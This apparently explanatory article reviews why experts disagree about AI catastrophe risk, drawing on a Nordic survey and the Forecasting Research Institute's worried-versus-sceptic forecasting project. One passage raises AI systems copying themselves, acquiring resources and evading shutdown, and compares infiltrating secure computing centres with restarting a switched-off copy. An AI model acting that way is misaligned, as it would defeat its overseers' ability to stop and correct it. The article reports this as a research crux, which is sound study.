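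Smaller groups of experts agree no more than larger ones. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and other experts on the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the chance at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the chance was low and the evidence very weak, and some said nobody knows enough to give a number.

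### Worried and sceptical forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's project tried to explain such disagreements. For eight weeks in 2023, its 22 participants read, made forecasts and argued with one another. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were specialists recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The worried group's median risk estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' barely moved, from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing public and political attention to the danger.

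The worried group and the sceptics could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of their disagreement. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction or other very severe harm over the next thousand years were similar, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

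The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. A LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wondered whether this crux required AI to infiltrate secure computing centres, which would be much harder than restarting a switched-off copy. Evidence from early 2026 suggested that agents could not yet reliably avoid shutdown.

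Much of the remaining disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary thought this difference was hard to avoid, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory, while a sceptic can point to the historical record.

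Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. He added that the worried group had more reason to be biased, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster could raise her estimate to 2 or 3 per cent without losing much. This is a milder version of the claim that the AI-doom view gives people meaning. It would explain why someone resists changing her mind, but the project collected no evidence about what participants gained from their beliefs.

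The organisers noticed that the sceptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered emails more readily, and wondered whether the sceptics were more conscientious. Some early readers of the full report guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences, but neither trait is a form of anxiety. Separate surveys have measured neuroticism in the AI safety community, but they didn't include these 22 people's explanations of their forecasts.

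The organisers would have learned little from a personality questionnaire, because a study of 22 people can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.57 or higher. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 would take nearly 200 people. They had also recruited the two groups from different professions and social circles, so if the worried participants had turned out more neurotic, their work or their friends could still have explained their forecasts.

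Forecasters' accuracy is easier to compare than their temperament, because most of the project's questions will have answers by 2030. But as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says of the institute's earlier tournament, nobody yet knows whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-term existential risks. Even if they do, a good record up to 2030 is only modest evidence that a person's forecasts for 2100 are accurate.
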